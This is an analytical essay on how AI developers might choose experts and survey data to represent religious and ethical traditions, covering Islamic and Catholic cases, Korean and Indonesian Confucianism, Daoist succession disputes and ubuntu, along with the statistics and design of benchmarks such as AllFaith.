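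*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes 800 questions in which each of the four options is correct according to a different Sunni school. A model's choices show which school it favours when nobody specifies one. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four about equally often, whereas GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 percent of the time. The answer key itself depends on a few authorities. AI models extracted the rulings from a single encyclopedia, and one professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked a sample of 213 questions from the legal part of the benchmark. Shia law is not covered.

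An even spread of answers across schools is a sensible test of bias, but it would serve a Maliki user badly, because they want the Maliki ruling every time. Abbas and colleagues built an inheritance calculator that shows the different divisions of the estate side by side when the schools disagree. A benchmark could reward that behaviour by giving full marks only to answers that state the main positions and who follows each.

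### Matching the expert to the question

A developer can choose an expert by asking who would be entitled to correct the AI's answer. If the answer tells a believer what her religion requires, the developer needs a jurist or office-holder whose rulings she follows. If it concerns how to speak to her, the developer needs someone who counsels believers. If it reports what adherents have taught and where they differed, the developer needs an academic. JaleesBench needs all three. For example, a jurist can say whether a woman's extensions are forbidden, but an experienced imam is a better judge of whether a refusal would drive her away.

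A second kind of expert should then look for what the first left out. AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, a pair of courses on AI for Christian and Muslim groups, worked roughly like this. Specialists in technology policy, ethics and the two faiths, many of them from universities, wrote the courses, and churches, mosques and a Muslim college in California and Washington State then tried them out.

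The most serious objection is that deciding which kind of authority should answer a question already takes sides. If a developer labels child marriage a question for jurists and consults the established councils, it treats the women of Cirebon as a subject for academic study rather than as authorities. Küng's views likewise get little weight if it labels papal infallibility a matter of official teaching. People who challenge an established reading usually also dispute who has the authority to answer the question, so a rule that assigns questions by existing competence will tend to favour those already in office.

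The objection is largely right, although a developer can limit the damage. Before collecting any answers, it can show the sorted list of questions to all three kinds of expert and to known dissenters, and let any of them claim a question. When two claim the same question, the developer puts both answers in the answer key and notes who follows each. In some cases, probably including child marriage, the developer will be unwilling to let its model present both answers as equally acceptable. It would then be applying its own ethics, and it should say so instead of searching for a jurist who agrees.

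## Official teaching, daily practice and surveys of adherents

Clergy, jurists and academics make up a tiny share of the people in any tradition. The other members often marry, eat, mourn and raise children in ways that no religious authority has approved. A developer that wants to describe a tradition has to decide how much weight to give these members' conduct, and then learn about it by interviewing a few of them or surveying many.

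### Lived religion

Every July in the early twentieth century, Italian immigrants in East Harlem, New York, carried a statue of the Virgin Mary through the streets. Women followed it barefoot, and people who had recovered from an illness brought wax models of the healed body part. Many of the immigrants seldom went to Mass. The Irish American clergy who dominated the archdiocese disapproved of the festival, and for decades the Italians had to worship in the church basement. In *The Madonna of 115th Street* (1985), the historian Robert Orsi reconstructed the festival and treated it as the immigrants' religion rather than a poor copy of the bishops'.

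Orsi's book helped start the study of lived religion. The sociologist Meredith McGuire argued in *Lived Religion* (2008) that the usual survey questions about denomination, belief and attendance miss much of what people do. People mix practices from several sources and seldom worry whether these fit together. Nancy Ammerman, also a sociologist, had 95 people in Boston and Atlanta photograph places that mattered to them and record diaries. In *Sacred Stories, Spiritual Tribes* (2013), she reported that those who noticed the sacred most in their daily lives were usually also active in a congregation. Lived religion is therefore not simply an alternative to following religious leaders.

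Scholars in this field mostly describe practice without judging whether it is faithful. Adherents do judge it, and they disagree about whether a widespread practice is evidence of their tradition's ethics or of how far people have departed from them.

### The pope's commission on birth control

The longest argument of this kind among Catholics concerns contraception. In 1963, soon after the pill came on the market, Pope John XXIII set up a small commission on birth control. His successor, Paul VI, enlarged it to about 70 members, including doctors, economists and a few married couples. One couple, Patrick and Patty Crowley of Chicago, led a lay organisation called the Christian Family Movement and had surveyed its members. Many of these devout couples said that avoiding sex on fertile days, the only method the Church allowed, had strained their marriages.

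In 1966 most of the commission concluded that contraception was not always wrong. They argued that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but that not every sexual act had to be. The bishops on the commission agreed by nine votes to three, with three abstentions. Four theologians dissented, mainly because popes had condemned contraception firmly and repeatedly. They argued that if the popes had been wrong for so long, Catholics would have little reason to trust the Church on other moral questions.

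Paul VI sided with the commission's minority. His encyclical *Humanae Vitae* (1968) teaches that every marital act must remain open to new life, although couples may limit sex to infertile days. He explained that the commission had not reached full agreement and that some of its criteria departed from the Church's constant teaching. Two months later, Canada's bishops said that Catholics who had honestly tried and failed to accept the ban on contraception could in good conscience do what seemed right to them.

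### What Catholics tell pollsters

Most American Catholics now agree with the commission's majority. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,787 Catholics, 84 percent said that the Church should allow birth control (Tevington and Smith, 2025, *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'*). Among those who attend Mass at least weekly, 72 percent said so, compared with 90 percent of the rest.

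The question was loosely worded, since the Church already permits natural methods of spacing births, but this explains little of the 84 percent. When Pew separately asked Americans whether using contraceptives is morally wrong, only 13 percent of Catholics said it was, according to the tables in Evans and Corichi's *Appendix* (2026). Opinion was similar in 2012, when 82 percent of US Catholics called birth control morally acceptable, according to Gallup's *Americans, Including Catholics, Say Birth Control Is Morally OK* (2012).

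However, only about one Catholic in twenty lives in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 3 percent of Christians in France call contraceptives morally unacceptable, compared with 20 percent in Brazil, 26 percent in Kenya and 41 percent in Nigeria. These figures combine Catholics with Protestants, so they don't measure Catholic opinion worldwide. They also combine churchgoers with people who are Christian mainly by upbringing, as The Tablet's *Moral attitudes vary starkly between Christians across the world, survey reveals* (2026) points out. Still, a model that presents the American 84 percent as "what Catholics think" would probably mislead a user in Nigeria.

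### The sense of the faithful

Catholics on both sides appeal to a doctrine called the *sensus fidei*, or sense of the faith. In a 1964 passage quoted by The Catholic Weekly, the Second Vatican Council taught that the whole body of believers "cannot err in matters of belief" when they agree "from the bishops to the last of the faithful". Reformers argue that a ban most of the faithful have refused for half a century lacks that agreement. They have also used this argument to support ordaining women. Aleteia (2014) describes a Catholic newspaper that backed the idea, citing the assent of the faithful in "countless conversations in parish halls".

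Defenders of the ban reply that the council was describing people who obey the magisterium. They can also cite the International Theological Commission (2014), a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. *Vatican publishes reflection on discerning essentials of faith* quotes the commission's conclusion that there is "no simple identification" between the sense of the faith and majority opinion, and that it has often been a minority who truly lived the faith. Catholic Culture's *The ITC's compelling exploration of the sensus fidei* lists the commission's conditions for sharing in this sense, including taking part in the Church's life and adhering to the magisterium.

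A pollster can apply the first of these two conditions by counting only Catholics who attend Mass every week, and 72 percent of them still want the Church to allow birth control. The second would exclude nearly all of that 72 percent because they hold that opinion. If only people who accept a teaching can show what the faithful believe about it, their belief can only confirm the teaching. The International Theological Commission did not go quite that far, since it allowed that resistance sometimes means leaders decided without consulting the faithful enough. Its text is only advisory, and one of the commission's members wrote in The Tablet's *search for the voice of the faithful* (2014) that the text is not a document of the magisterium.

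The reformers also lack the agreement that the doctrine requires. The council spoke of universal agreement, but 27 percent of weekly attenders oppose any change, and every pope since 1968 has opposed it too.

The underlying dispute is whether Catholics already know the right answer before anyone looks at a survey. When a Gallup poll in May 2026 found that the share of Americans who accept birth control had fallen to a record low of 83 percent, Bishop James Conley of Nebraska welcomed a "trend toward more sound moral reasoning", according to Zeale (2026). In Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026), Joseph Meaney of the National Catholic Bioethics Center said that "what is right is not necessarily popular", but that such polls help to show how well people have learned it. Both men treat a poll as a measure of how many people accept a truth already established, while reformers see the experience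 of millions of married Catholics as part of how the Church finds out what is true.

Other traditions have their own rules about how much practice counts. When rabbis in the Talmud are unsure of the law, they are sometimes told to go and see what the people do. The Talmud also holds that a court should not impose a decree that most of the community cannot bear. Islamic jurists use local custom to settle matters that scripture leaves open, such as the amount of a fair dowry, but custom cannot permit what scripture forbids, such as wine. A developer should therefore ask a tradition's own scholars how much weight common practice carries before interpreting a survey of its adherents.

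### Breaking a rule and rejecting it

Even scholars who give practice some weight need to know how people judge their own behaviour. A Catholic man who cheats on his wife and is ashamed of it has broken a rule he accepts, while a Catholic woman who takes the pill and sees nothing wrong with it has rejected a rule. A researcher who counted only behaviour would record both as departing from official teaching.

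Evans and Corichi report that 92 percent of US Catholics call an extramarital affair morally wrong, so the fact that some Catholics have affairs is not evidence that Catholic ethics permits them. Only 13 percent say this about using contraceptives, so there is a real disagreement within the Church about the ethics of contraception, whichever side is right.

Pew Research Center offers "not a moral issue" as a third option in its surveys, and that answer is harder to interpret than the other two. In Pew's surveys, 45 percent of US Catholics chose it for contraceptives. In Turkey, 55 percent of Muslims called drinking alcohol unacceptable, 12 percent called it acceptable, and 28 percent said it was not a moral issue. Some of that 28 percent may see nothing wrong with drinking, while others may consider it a matter between the drinker and God, which is a religious view. An interviewer would have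 to ask them which they meant.

### Fifteen Hindus in Bangladesh

For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practising Hindus from Bangladesh, mostly about what AI systems had told or shown them. They found the ten men and five women, aged 25 to 63, through personal networks, Facebook groups and community outreach. The interviews took place on Zoom, in Bengali or English, and lasted about 40 minutes on average.

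One man asked a chatbot about caste and got the answer that it depends on a person's "qualities and duties". Scripture can reasonably be read that way, but he said people in Bangladesh inherit their caste. When he asked for pictures of different castes, the Brahmin wore a kind of turban he had never seen on a Bangladeshi Brahmin. He also mentioned fish, which many Indian Brahmins avoid but Bengali Brahmins commonly eat. A woman who asked about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, got an answer about the god Rama. Another participant complained that chatbots favour stories about gods in human form over philosophies in which ultimate reality has no form.

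Another man described caste norms under which he, as a non-Brahmin, should not touch certain scriptures. He asked a chatbot what was in them, which he called a "loophole". If a survey had asked whether he accepts the restriction, neither yes nor no would have been accurate, because he obeyed the rule against touching the scriptures but found another way to learn their contents.

A study of this size can show that a problem exists and what it is like, but not how common it is. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen users has met it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. This is about 96 percent for a problem that affects one user in five, but 54 percent for one that affects one in twenty. Fifteen interviews are therefore likely to reveal common problems and will miss many rarer ones. The real chances are less certain because Das and colleagues did not choose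 people at random. Two men also supply nearly half of the long quotations. The researchers say their findings are specific to this setting and not meant to be generalised to other Hindus.

But Das and colleagues learned things a large survey would probably have missed, because whoever writes a survey has to know about Ramthakur before asking about him. A developer could start with interviews like these, turn what people say into test questions, and then use a larger sample to see how often the problems occur.

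### The AllFaith benchmark

The consortium behind the study of religious conversion also produced a much larger measurement, the AllFaith benchmark (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*). It tests whether AI models mention religion when they answer everyday questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty.

Two AI models and then human reviewers reduced about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to 205 questions, such as "How can I get over my depression?" The AI models' instructions were to keep only questions that do not mention religion but for which religion should be part of a strong answer. Religious contributors supplied another 138 questions, for a total of 343.

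The researchers then surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each person rated ten questions on how strongly they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The researchers compared these ratings with the models' answers and kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch. They put those questions to 27 models, and another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the replies. Any mention of religion earned full credit, even a suggestion to pray or see a priest. On average, the models mentioned religion in about 8 percent of their answers.

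Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that people expected religion in answers about grief and loss 59 percent of the time, while the models mentioned it 16 percent of the time. For questions about personal ethics, the figures were 45 and 5 percent.

The researchers' choice of questions makes these gaps larger. Suppose the gaps on all 343 questions were spread evenly from −20 points, where models mention religion more than people expect, to +60. The average gap would be 20 points. The 150 largest would run from about 25 to 60 points and average more than 42, even though the models' behaviour was the same. Also, only about 33 people rated each question, so some questions probably made the final list because their raters happened to be unusually devout. Asking new people about the same 150 questions would probably produce smaller gaps.

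Choosing hard questions is a reasonable way to test whether next year's models do better, but it is misleading to quote the resulting gap as a measure of how badly AI treats religion in general. Across the full set of 343 questions, people's average rating was about 3, or "maybe", and their ratings correlated only weakly with the models' behaviour (*r* = 0.257). Models seldom mentioned religion there either, so the basic finding holds. But Brigham Young University (BYU) announced that "most people expect religious perspectives" in answers to ethics questions, which is hard to reconcile with "maybe" or with the 45 percent that Axios reports.

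There are other reasons for caution. The survey asked about questions that come up between "two ordinary people", and someone who expects a neighbour to mention God may not want a chatbot to do so. In one example that Wingate and colleagues print, GPT-5.4 was asked "How old is the universe?" It answered about 13.8 billion years and scored zero for religion, but many believers would be content with that answer. In another, it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, and still scored zero. The researchers also list grief in their results among the topics on which models mention religion relatively often, but in their discussion they list it among the lowest. They may have been referring to different sets of questions, but their main conclusion, that models treat religion as philosophy rather than as practical help, depends partly on which statement is right.

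### Who made the benchmark

A Latter-day Saint apostle gave the keynote address when the consortium's four religious universities presented the results in Athens in May 2026. Of the 138 contributed questions, 60 came from Latter-day Saint materials, 28 from Jewish technologists, 26 from Notre Dame and 24 from Baylor. Of the 41 contributed questions in the final benchmark, 26 are from Latter-day Saint materials. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation is listed as a contributor. The B. H. Roberts Foundation, which is named after a Latter-day Saint leader and employs one of the researchers, provided part of the money.

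Religious universities have an interest in showing that AI neglects religion, but secular companies may have overlooked the question for equally biased reasons. The researchers published their prompts, sources and a list of limitations, which lets outsiders find the problems described above. BYU Magazine's *Schooling AI on Faith* (2026) reports that Wingate hopes more universities and faiths will join.

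What a benchmark counts matters more than who paid for it. In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), a Baylor ethicist says the consortium wants to test whether models reflect "our lived traditions". Counting mentions of religion cannot test this, because a model that told every grieving user to see a priest would get a perfect score, even when the user was Buddhist.

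### Annotators and their religion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans, including religious groups, using OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 Pew survey questions. For each question, the researchers measured how far a model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match a group's. Models trained only on text came closest to Protestants, Catholics, moderates and people on lower incomes. Models that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated people with no religion. All the models were poor matches for people who often attend religious services.

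Companies have long since replaced those models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But they suggest that annotators can change which believers a model's answers resemble, and developers have often not known what their annotators believe. When OpenAI described its annotators in 2022, it listed their nationality, age and education but not their religion.

The PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, was an improvement. It contains conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 models, and participants described their religion in their own words. Roughly half had no religion and about a third were Christian, which left only a few dozen Muslims and Jews. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) is much larger, with nearly 200,000 comparisons of answers, but its annotators were in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India,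 none of which has a Muslim or Buddhist majority.

An annotator's stated religion does not show whether her answers reflect its teaching. A Muslim annotator who is asked which of two answers about fasting she prefers may pick the friendlier one because she likes its tone. If the developer asked her which answer her imam would approve, she might pick the other. The first question is about her preferences and the second is about official teaching as she understands it, so a dataset should record which one she answered.

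### What 22 people can tell a developer

Jews make up about 2 percent of American adults. In a sample of 1,125 people, that is about 22. The margin of error for a percentage near 50, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 22) ≈ 0.21,

or 21 percentage points. If half of the 22 expected religion in an answer, the true share among American Jews could be anywhere from 29 to 71 percent. For Muslims, who are about 1 percent of adults, there would be 11 people and a margin of about 30 points.

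Results for single questions are even less reliable. Each person in the AllFaith survey rated ten of the 343 questions, so 22 people would supply 220 ratings, fewer than one per question on average. To bring the margin of error for a 2 percent group down to 5 points, a pollster would need about 384 members of the group, and therefore a general sample of more than 19,000. Deliberately recruiting extra people from the small group is usually cheaper.

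Pollsters count some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. This weighting widens the margin of error because it leaves them with less information than the number of interviews suggests. Tevington and Smith had 166 interviews with Catholics who go to Mass once or twice a month, but after weighting these gave only as much information as 90 unweighted interviews, with a margin of 10.3 points. At the same rate, 22 interviews would be equivalent to about 12, with a margin of about 28 points. None of these margins accounts for the people a survey never reaches, such as recent immigrants who do not read English.

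Pew leaves groups out of its reports when it has too few interviews with them. That is honest, but a developer who reads only the published tables may not notice who is missing.

### Who counts as a Catholic in a survey

How a survey defines membership can change its result as much as sampling error does. According to Catholic News Agency's *Nearly half of Americans have a connection to Catholicism, new report finds* (2025), 20 percent of US adults identify as Catholic, another 9 percent call themselves culturally Catholic, and a further 9 percent are former Catholics.

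Counting only Catholics who attend Mass weekly, rather than all Catholics, changes the size of the majority on contraception, but on women priests it changes whether a majority is in favor. Pew found that 59 percent of all Catholics said the Church should ordain women, compared with 41 percent of weekly attenders. A reformer and a traditionalist could therefore each cite the same survey to claim that most Catholics agree with them.

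Counting adherents by official rolls gives a third answer, because the rolls often include people who have drifted away. The Catholic Church still counts people it baptised, including many who would tell a pollster they have no religion. In Brazil's 2010 census, about 227,000 people identified as Latter-day Saints, while their church's records listed more than 1.1 million. A developer that used the church's figure to decide how much weight to give Latter-day Saints in Brazil would give them about five times as much as one that used the census.

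Attendance is a poor measure of devotion in some traditions. Many Hindus worship mainly at home, and in many Muslim communities women attend Friday prayers less often than men. A developer that counted only regular attenders as serious adherents would exclude some of the most devout people from its results.

### A weighted average of moral views

The weighted average of moral views that Sam Altman proposed for ChatGPT depends on all of these choices, and someone has to set the weights. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report that 5 percent of adults in Sweden and 93 percent in Indonesia consider homosexuality morally wrong. Weighting the two countries equally gives an average of 49 percent, while weighting every person equally gives about 90 percent because Indonesia has far more people. Neither average establishes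 how a model should answer a Swedish user.

Following the majority on each question can also produce a moral code that nobody holds. For example, a tradition might have three groups of equal size. The first forbids alcohol and gambling but allows lending at interest, the second forbids alcohol and interest but allows gambling, and the third forbids gambling and interest but allows alcohol. Two of the three groups forbid each practice, so a model that followed the majority would forbid all three and be stricter than any group it was meant to represent.

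Some disagreements within a tradition cannot be resolved by averaging the positions. Some rabbis consider a brain-dead patient dead and others consider the patient alive, and a family deciding about a ventilator cannot use an answer in between.

Altman may have meant only that a model's default behaviour should follow broad agreement where it exists, which is more sensible. At least half of adults in each of the 25 countries that Evans and colleagues cover say that married people should not have affairs, and the median is 77 percent. An average answer to such a question is close to what many people believe, but it is least useful there because a developer needs help with disputed questions.

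A model could also give each answer as often as people hold it, which Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call distributional pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model that matched the views of US Catholics in this way would tell about one user in eight that contraception is wrong, regardless of who was asking. The paper also describes steerable models, which answer from the perspective the user chooses. If a woman says she is Catholic and asks about the pill, such a model could tell her that the Church forbids it and that most American Catholics, including most who go to Mass every week, think the Church should allow it. It could then ask which of the two she wanted to know about.

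## Confucianism, Daoism and other traditions without religious institutions

Confucianism has no clergy, no membership roll and no council that rules for all Confucians. A Korean woman might ask a chatbot whether she must fry pancakes for her husband's ancestors, a duty that many Koreans would call Confucian. No Confucian body can settle her question the way the Catholic Church has ruled on the contraceptive pill, whether or not individual Catholics agree. Daoism has priests but no undisputed head, and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic, has neither priests nor scripture. A developer that wants to consult these traditions will still find many people who claim to speak for them, and the easiest to reach are philosophers who publish in English.

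### Who answers for Confucius?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of ethics Confucianism is. Two American scholars, Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, find "role ethics" in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. On their reading, relationships make people who they are, and each role, such as daughter or teacher, brings its own duties. Other scholars find virtue ethics, care ethics or an ethics of duty in the same book. *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, raises a problem for a simple version of role ethics. If being a good father meant only behaving like other fathers, nobody could criticise a bad custom, yet according to the *Analects*, people should judge how well others fill their roles.

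Chinese philosophers also disagree about politics. Mou Zongsan, who left the mainland in 1949, argued that Confucian morality needs democracy to be complete. Jiang Qing, who founded a private academy in Guizhou, rejects Western-style democracy and wants a parliament with a chamber of Confucian scholars.

The Chinese government uses Confucius for its own purposes. Red Guards wrecked his tomb in 1966, but in 2014 Xi Jinping addressed a conference marking the 2,565th anniversary of his birth. According to *The Invention of Indonesian Confucianism* (Chuarsa, 2017), mainland China treats Confucianism as a philosophy of national significance, not as one of its five recognised religions. Officials can therefore quote Confucius on harmony without clergy objecting that he also expected ministers to correct their rulers. Their statements are good evidence of what the government wants from Confucius,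 but not of what he taught.

Korea has something closer to a religious authority. Seonggyungwan, founded in 1398 as the royal academy, has a committee that rules on ritual. In September 2022 the committee published a standard for the table families set for their ancestors at Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival. It said that nine dishes were enough and that *jeon*, pancakes that women spend hours frying, were unnecessary. The Korea Times' *Simplified Chuseok rituals* (2022) called the change late but welcome. According to The Asia Business Daily's *No Need to Fry Jeon on Chuseok... It's Not Proper*, the committee's chairman, Choi Young-gap, said that a rite which "causes suffering or discord within families" is undesirable.

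The *Family Rituals* of Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century Chinese philosopher, supported Choi's position. The manual guided Korean ritual for centuries, and it prescribes only light food at Lunar New Year, according to Kwon (2021). In 2023 the committee cut the minimum for *jesa*, the wider set of ancestral rites, from 15 items to eight and allowed fried chicken and ramen, according to Daum News' *'It's OK to put fried chicken, ramen on jesa table'* (2023).

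Families don't have to obey the committee, which Choi set up himself. Its influence comes mostly from newspapers and from relatives who want to cook less. Seonggyungwan also surveyed 1,500 adults and found that 62.2 percent still perform *jesa* and 55.9 percent are considering giving it up. Daum News reported this under the headline *Over half of Koreans say they won't continue jesa* (2023), which overstates the finding because those respondents were only considering stopping.

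In South Korea's 2015 census, only about 0.2 percent of people gave Confucianism as their religion. A developer that recruited only self-described Confucians would miss nearly everyone who keeps the ancestral rites. Counting every family that keeps them as Confucian would also be a mistake. Some people believe that the dead attend the ritual meal, others want to please a grandmother, and many Korean Catholics hold a version of the rite with their Church's permission.

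The Confucian body that most resembles a church is in Indonesia, where state recognition of religions made that form useful. The government recognised Confucianism as a religion in 1965 but withdrew recognition in the late 1970s, while President Suharto was pressing Chinese Indonesians to assimilate. The state restored recognition after Suharto's fall in 1998, and a February 2006 edict required local administrations to comply, according to Religion Watch (2007). The national council, MATAKIN, standardised worship. On Sundays a leader rings a bell three times, the congregation declares an eight-part creed, and a preacher gives a sermon.

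Chuarsa, reporting on research by the anthropologist Evi Sutrisno, traces this pattern partly to Kang Youwei, a Chinese reformer who admired how Christian churches were organised. Indonesian Confucians call Confucius a prophet. They also use *Tian*, or heaven, as the equivalent of the one God in Indonesia's state ideology, although *Tian* has no personal attributes and does not intervene in human life. Other Chinese Indonesians, who pray individually at temples that also house Daoist and Buddhist figures, split from the Confucians over the new ritual.

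Fulcrum's *Will the Confucian Religion Develop Further in Indonesia?* puts the Confucian share of the country's population at 0.8 percent in 1971 and 0.03 percent in 2020, or about 80,000 people. A developer looking for a Confucian organisation with a creed and an office to contact would probably find MATAKIN, Indonesia's Confucian council, first. It would be a good body to consult about Indonesian Confucians, but a Korean family would hardly recognise its Sunday service.

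### The heirs of Zhang Daoling

Daoism has two main ordained traditions. Quanzhen monks and nuns live in celibate communities, while Zhengyi priests, who usually marry, conduct funerals, exorcisms and festivals for neighbours who seldom call themselves Daoists. A priest can explain what a funeral is for, but his ordination does not authorise him to speak for the families who hire him.

The nearest thing Daoism has to a head is the Celestial Master. Daoists hold that the deified Laozi gave Zhang Daoling this title in 142 CE. From about the ninth century, a Zhang family at Longhushan, a mountain in Jiangxi, passed the title down by inheritance. With imperial support, the family came to regulate ordination across China. Nineteenth-century Western visitors called the holder the "Daoist Pope".

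Zhang Enpu, the 63rd Celestial Master, left Longhushan in April 1949 and spent his last twenty years in Taiwan (Li 2014, *The 63rd Celestial Master Zhang Enpu's Twenty Years in Taiwan*, in Chinese). His heirs quarrelled over the succession. Since the 64th Celestial Master died in 2008, two men in Taiwan and several on the mainland have claimed to be the 65th.

One mainland claimant, Zhang Jintao, holds the mountain, where in November 2024 he presided over the ordination of 396 priests, some of them from Taiwan, Europe and America, on behalf of the state-controlled China Taoist Association. This account comes from He (2024), *Taiwanese, Western Taoist Priests Ordained by the CCP-Controlled China Taoist Association*, published in Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns against religious repression in China. Neither the ceremony nor the government's backing proves his descent, and followers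 of a rival need not accept his rulings. A consultant who wants to know about funerals can interview priests from both sides without taking a position on the dispute, but would be taking one by announcing that "the head of Daoism" has approved a model specification.

Many people outside China know Daoism only as a book, the *Daodejing*, a classic attributed to Laozi. Stephen Mitchell, whose bestselling English version came out in 1988, did not read Chinese. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes that AI agents might learn from the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, roughly acting without forcing things, if training rewarded "low-impact, reversible actions that still meet goals". The only work it cites on *wu-wei* is an article about the idea's influence in Vietnam.

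The proposal may be good engineering, though AI researchers had already suggested penalties for side effects without drawing on Laozi. Ghasemi and Crowley also warn that ethical concepts differ between communities and ask designers to state which values they have chosen. But a Zhengyi priest, whose work includes petitioning celestial officials and driving out demons, might find little of his religion in the proposal.

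### Metz's ubuntu and its critics

*Ubuntu* means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and people often explain it with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has turned it into a moral theory with a single principle, which is roughly that an act is wrong because it is unfriendly (*Just the beginning for ubuntu*, Metz, 2014). For Metz, being friendly means sharing a way of life with people, by feeling a sense of togetherness and taking part in joint projects. It also means caring for their quality of life, by doing what is likely to make them better off, for their own sake.

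Metz was replying to *The end of ubuntu*, in which Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) describe the promotion of ubuntu in South Africa after apartheid as a project of the new black elite. They argue that politicians tell a story of return to a harmonious past, which leaves little room for other ways of being African. They also say that ubuntu needs small, close communities in which people depend on one another, and that industry and city life have largely destroyed these communities.

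Metz concedes much of the political criticism but argues that it no more refutes the ethic than Social Darwinists' misuse of evolutionary theory refutes evolution. Against the second argument, he points out that ubuntu has always included hospitality to strangers. He also thinks old practices can take new forms. Villagers once went from field to field to harvest one another's crops, and a government could organise builders, book donors and retired people in a similar spirit to give schools libraries. Even an impersonal bureaucracy can express ubuntu, because it gives up some closeness with clients to meet many more people's needs.

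Matolino answered that this defence was dogmatic. Other defenders of ubuntu do not share Metz's theory. *Ubuntu, umuntu and ubuntu*, another reply to the critics, presents the ethic as a demand that people perfect themselves by developing the excellence of ubuntu. The difference can matter in practice, for example if an official in Durban asks whether ubuntu obliges her to give her cousin a job. Under Metz's theory, she should follow impartial rules for the sake of everyone the state serves. A perfectionist would ask what sort of person the decision would make her, and Matolino might tell her to look for guidance elsewhere.

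AI developers should be careful how they cite Metz, because he holds that a moral theory's truth does not depend on where it arose or how many people accept it. He is therefore recommending a theory that he found promising in African thought, and its success would not show that most Africans believe it.

Wakanyi Hoffman, who took part in Anthropic's talks, approaches ubuntu as a Kenyan storyteller and researcher. Anthropic says its first conversations were with "religious, philosophical, and cultural communities", a description broad enough to include a tradition with no clergy. In an interview with the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, Hoffman described ethics as "safeguarding right relationships" and said that AI in Africa should take account of how communities are made up, because African cultures are "predominantly communal". A storyteller may well have good advice on how people learn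 to treat one another. But Hoffman's remark about African cultures is a factual claim about more than a billion people, and Matolino and Kwindingwi would dispute it for modern South Africa.

### How a reading loses its author

Robotics researchers already draw on Ames's reading of Confucius. Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, use "Confucian ethics" as a single framework for how a robot should reason, speak and act. In another 2020 paper, Zhu et al. cite Ames and use Confucian ethics to argue that a robot should rebuke people who propose to break moral norms, even if the rebuke is impolite. Novum's *Ritualizing Robots* (2021), an article about Zhu's work, presents the disputed reading as fact, stating that Confucians act rightly by knowing what their roles require and doing it.

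Writers on technology ethics also rely on Metz for their accounts of ubuntu. Kroeze, writing on information systems ethics, cites a single 2007 article by Metz for the statement that ubuntu and related values are typical of sub-Saharan Africa. *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics* (Wright, 2021) introduces ubuntu to readers of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute by summarising one of Metz's talks. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a plan for African schools, credits Metz with the "moral-philosophical grounding" of ubuntu in AI ethics. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (Segun, 2024) is more careful and attributes values to versions of African ethics "available in the literature". That wording is accurate, but most Africans have not contributed to that literature.

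This problem comes from citation habits, and Metz is not to blame for it. An AI researcher with one paragraph for African ethics needs a clear principle in English, and Metz supplies one. He calls his theory an interpretation, and his reply to Matolino and Kwindingwi names 26 other people whose work on ubuntu they had not discussed, including Desmond Tutu and Nelson Mandela.

*PICACO* (2025), a paper on aligning models with several values at once, shows how little of a tradition this process can preserve. One example labelled "Confucianism" scores a model's reply on benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. A passage about kindness and empathy that does not mention parents, ancestors or ritual gets 10 for benevolence and 3 for tradition.

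Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, objects that AI ethicists generally assume that ubuntu is pan-African and clear enough to apply. He examined five African countries' national AI strategies and found ubuntu only in Benin's, and there only indirectly. One drafter of UNESCO's recommendation on AI has explained that its passage on living in "interconnected societies" was meant to cover Buddhism and Taoism as well as ubuntu, so engineers can learn little from it about any one of the three.

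Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) makes the related complaint that many papers praise ubuntu's care and solidarity and then analyse AI much as they would have without it. The blog makes an exception for work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who criticise patriarchal versions of ubuntu and ask what mines and electronic waste do to women who farm nearby.

### Advocates and evidence from practice

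The easier remedy is to treat each academic as an advocate of one reading of the tradition. A developer would record Metz's principle as "Metz's theory of ubuntu", ask Matolino what is wrong with it, and keep both views. It could do the same with Ames and a critic of role ethics. This takes little more work than another interview, and it keeps each theory attributed to its author.

A weakness of using advocates is that they may have too much in common. Two philosophers can argue for years about whether ubuntu is a sound theory and both overlook practical questions, such as who cooks for visitors. The developer also chooses the advocates, and will tend to choose people whose papers it can read.

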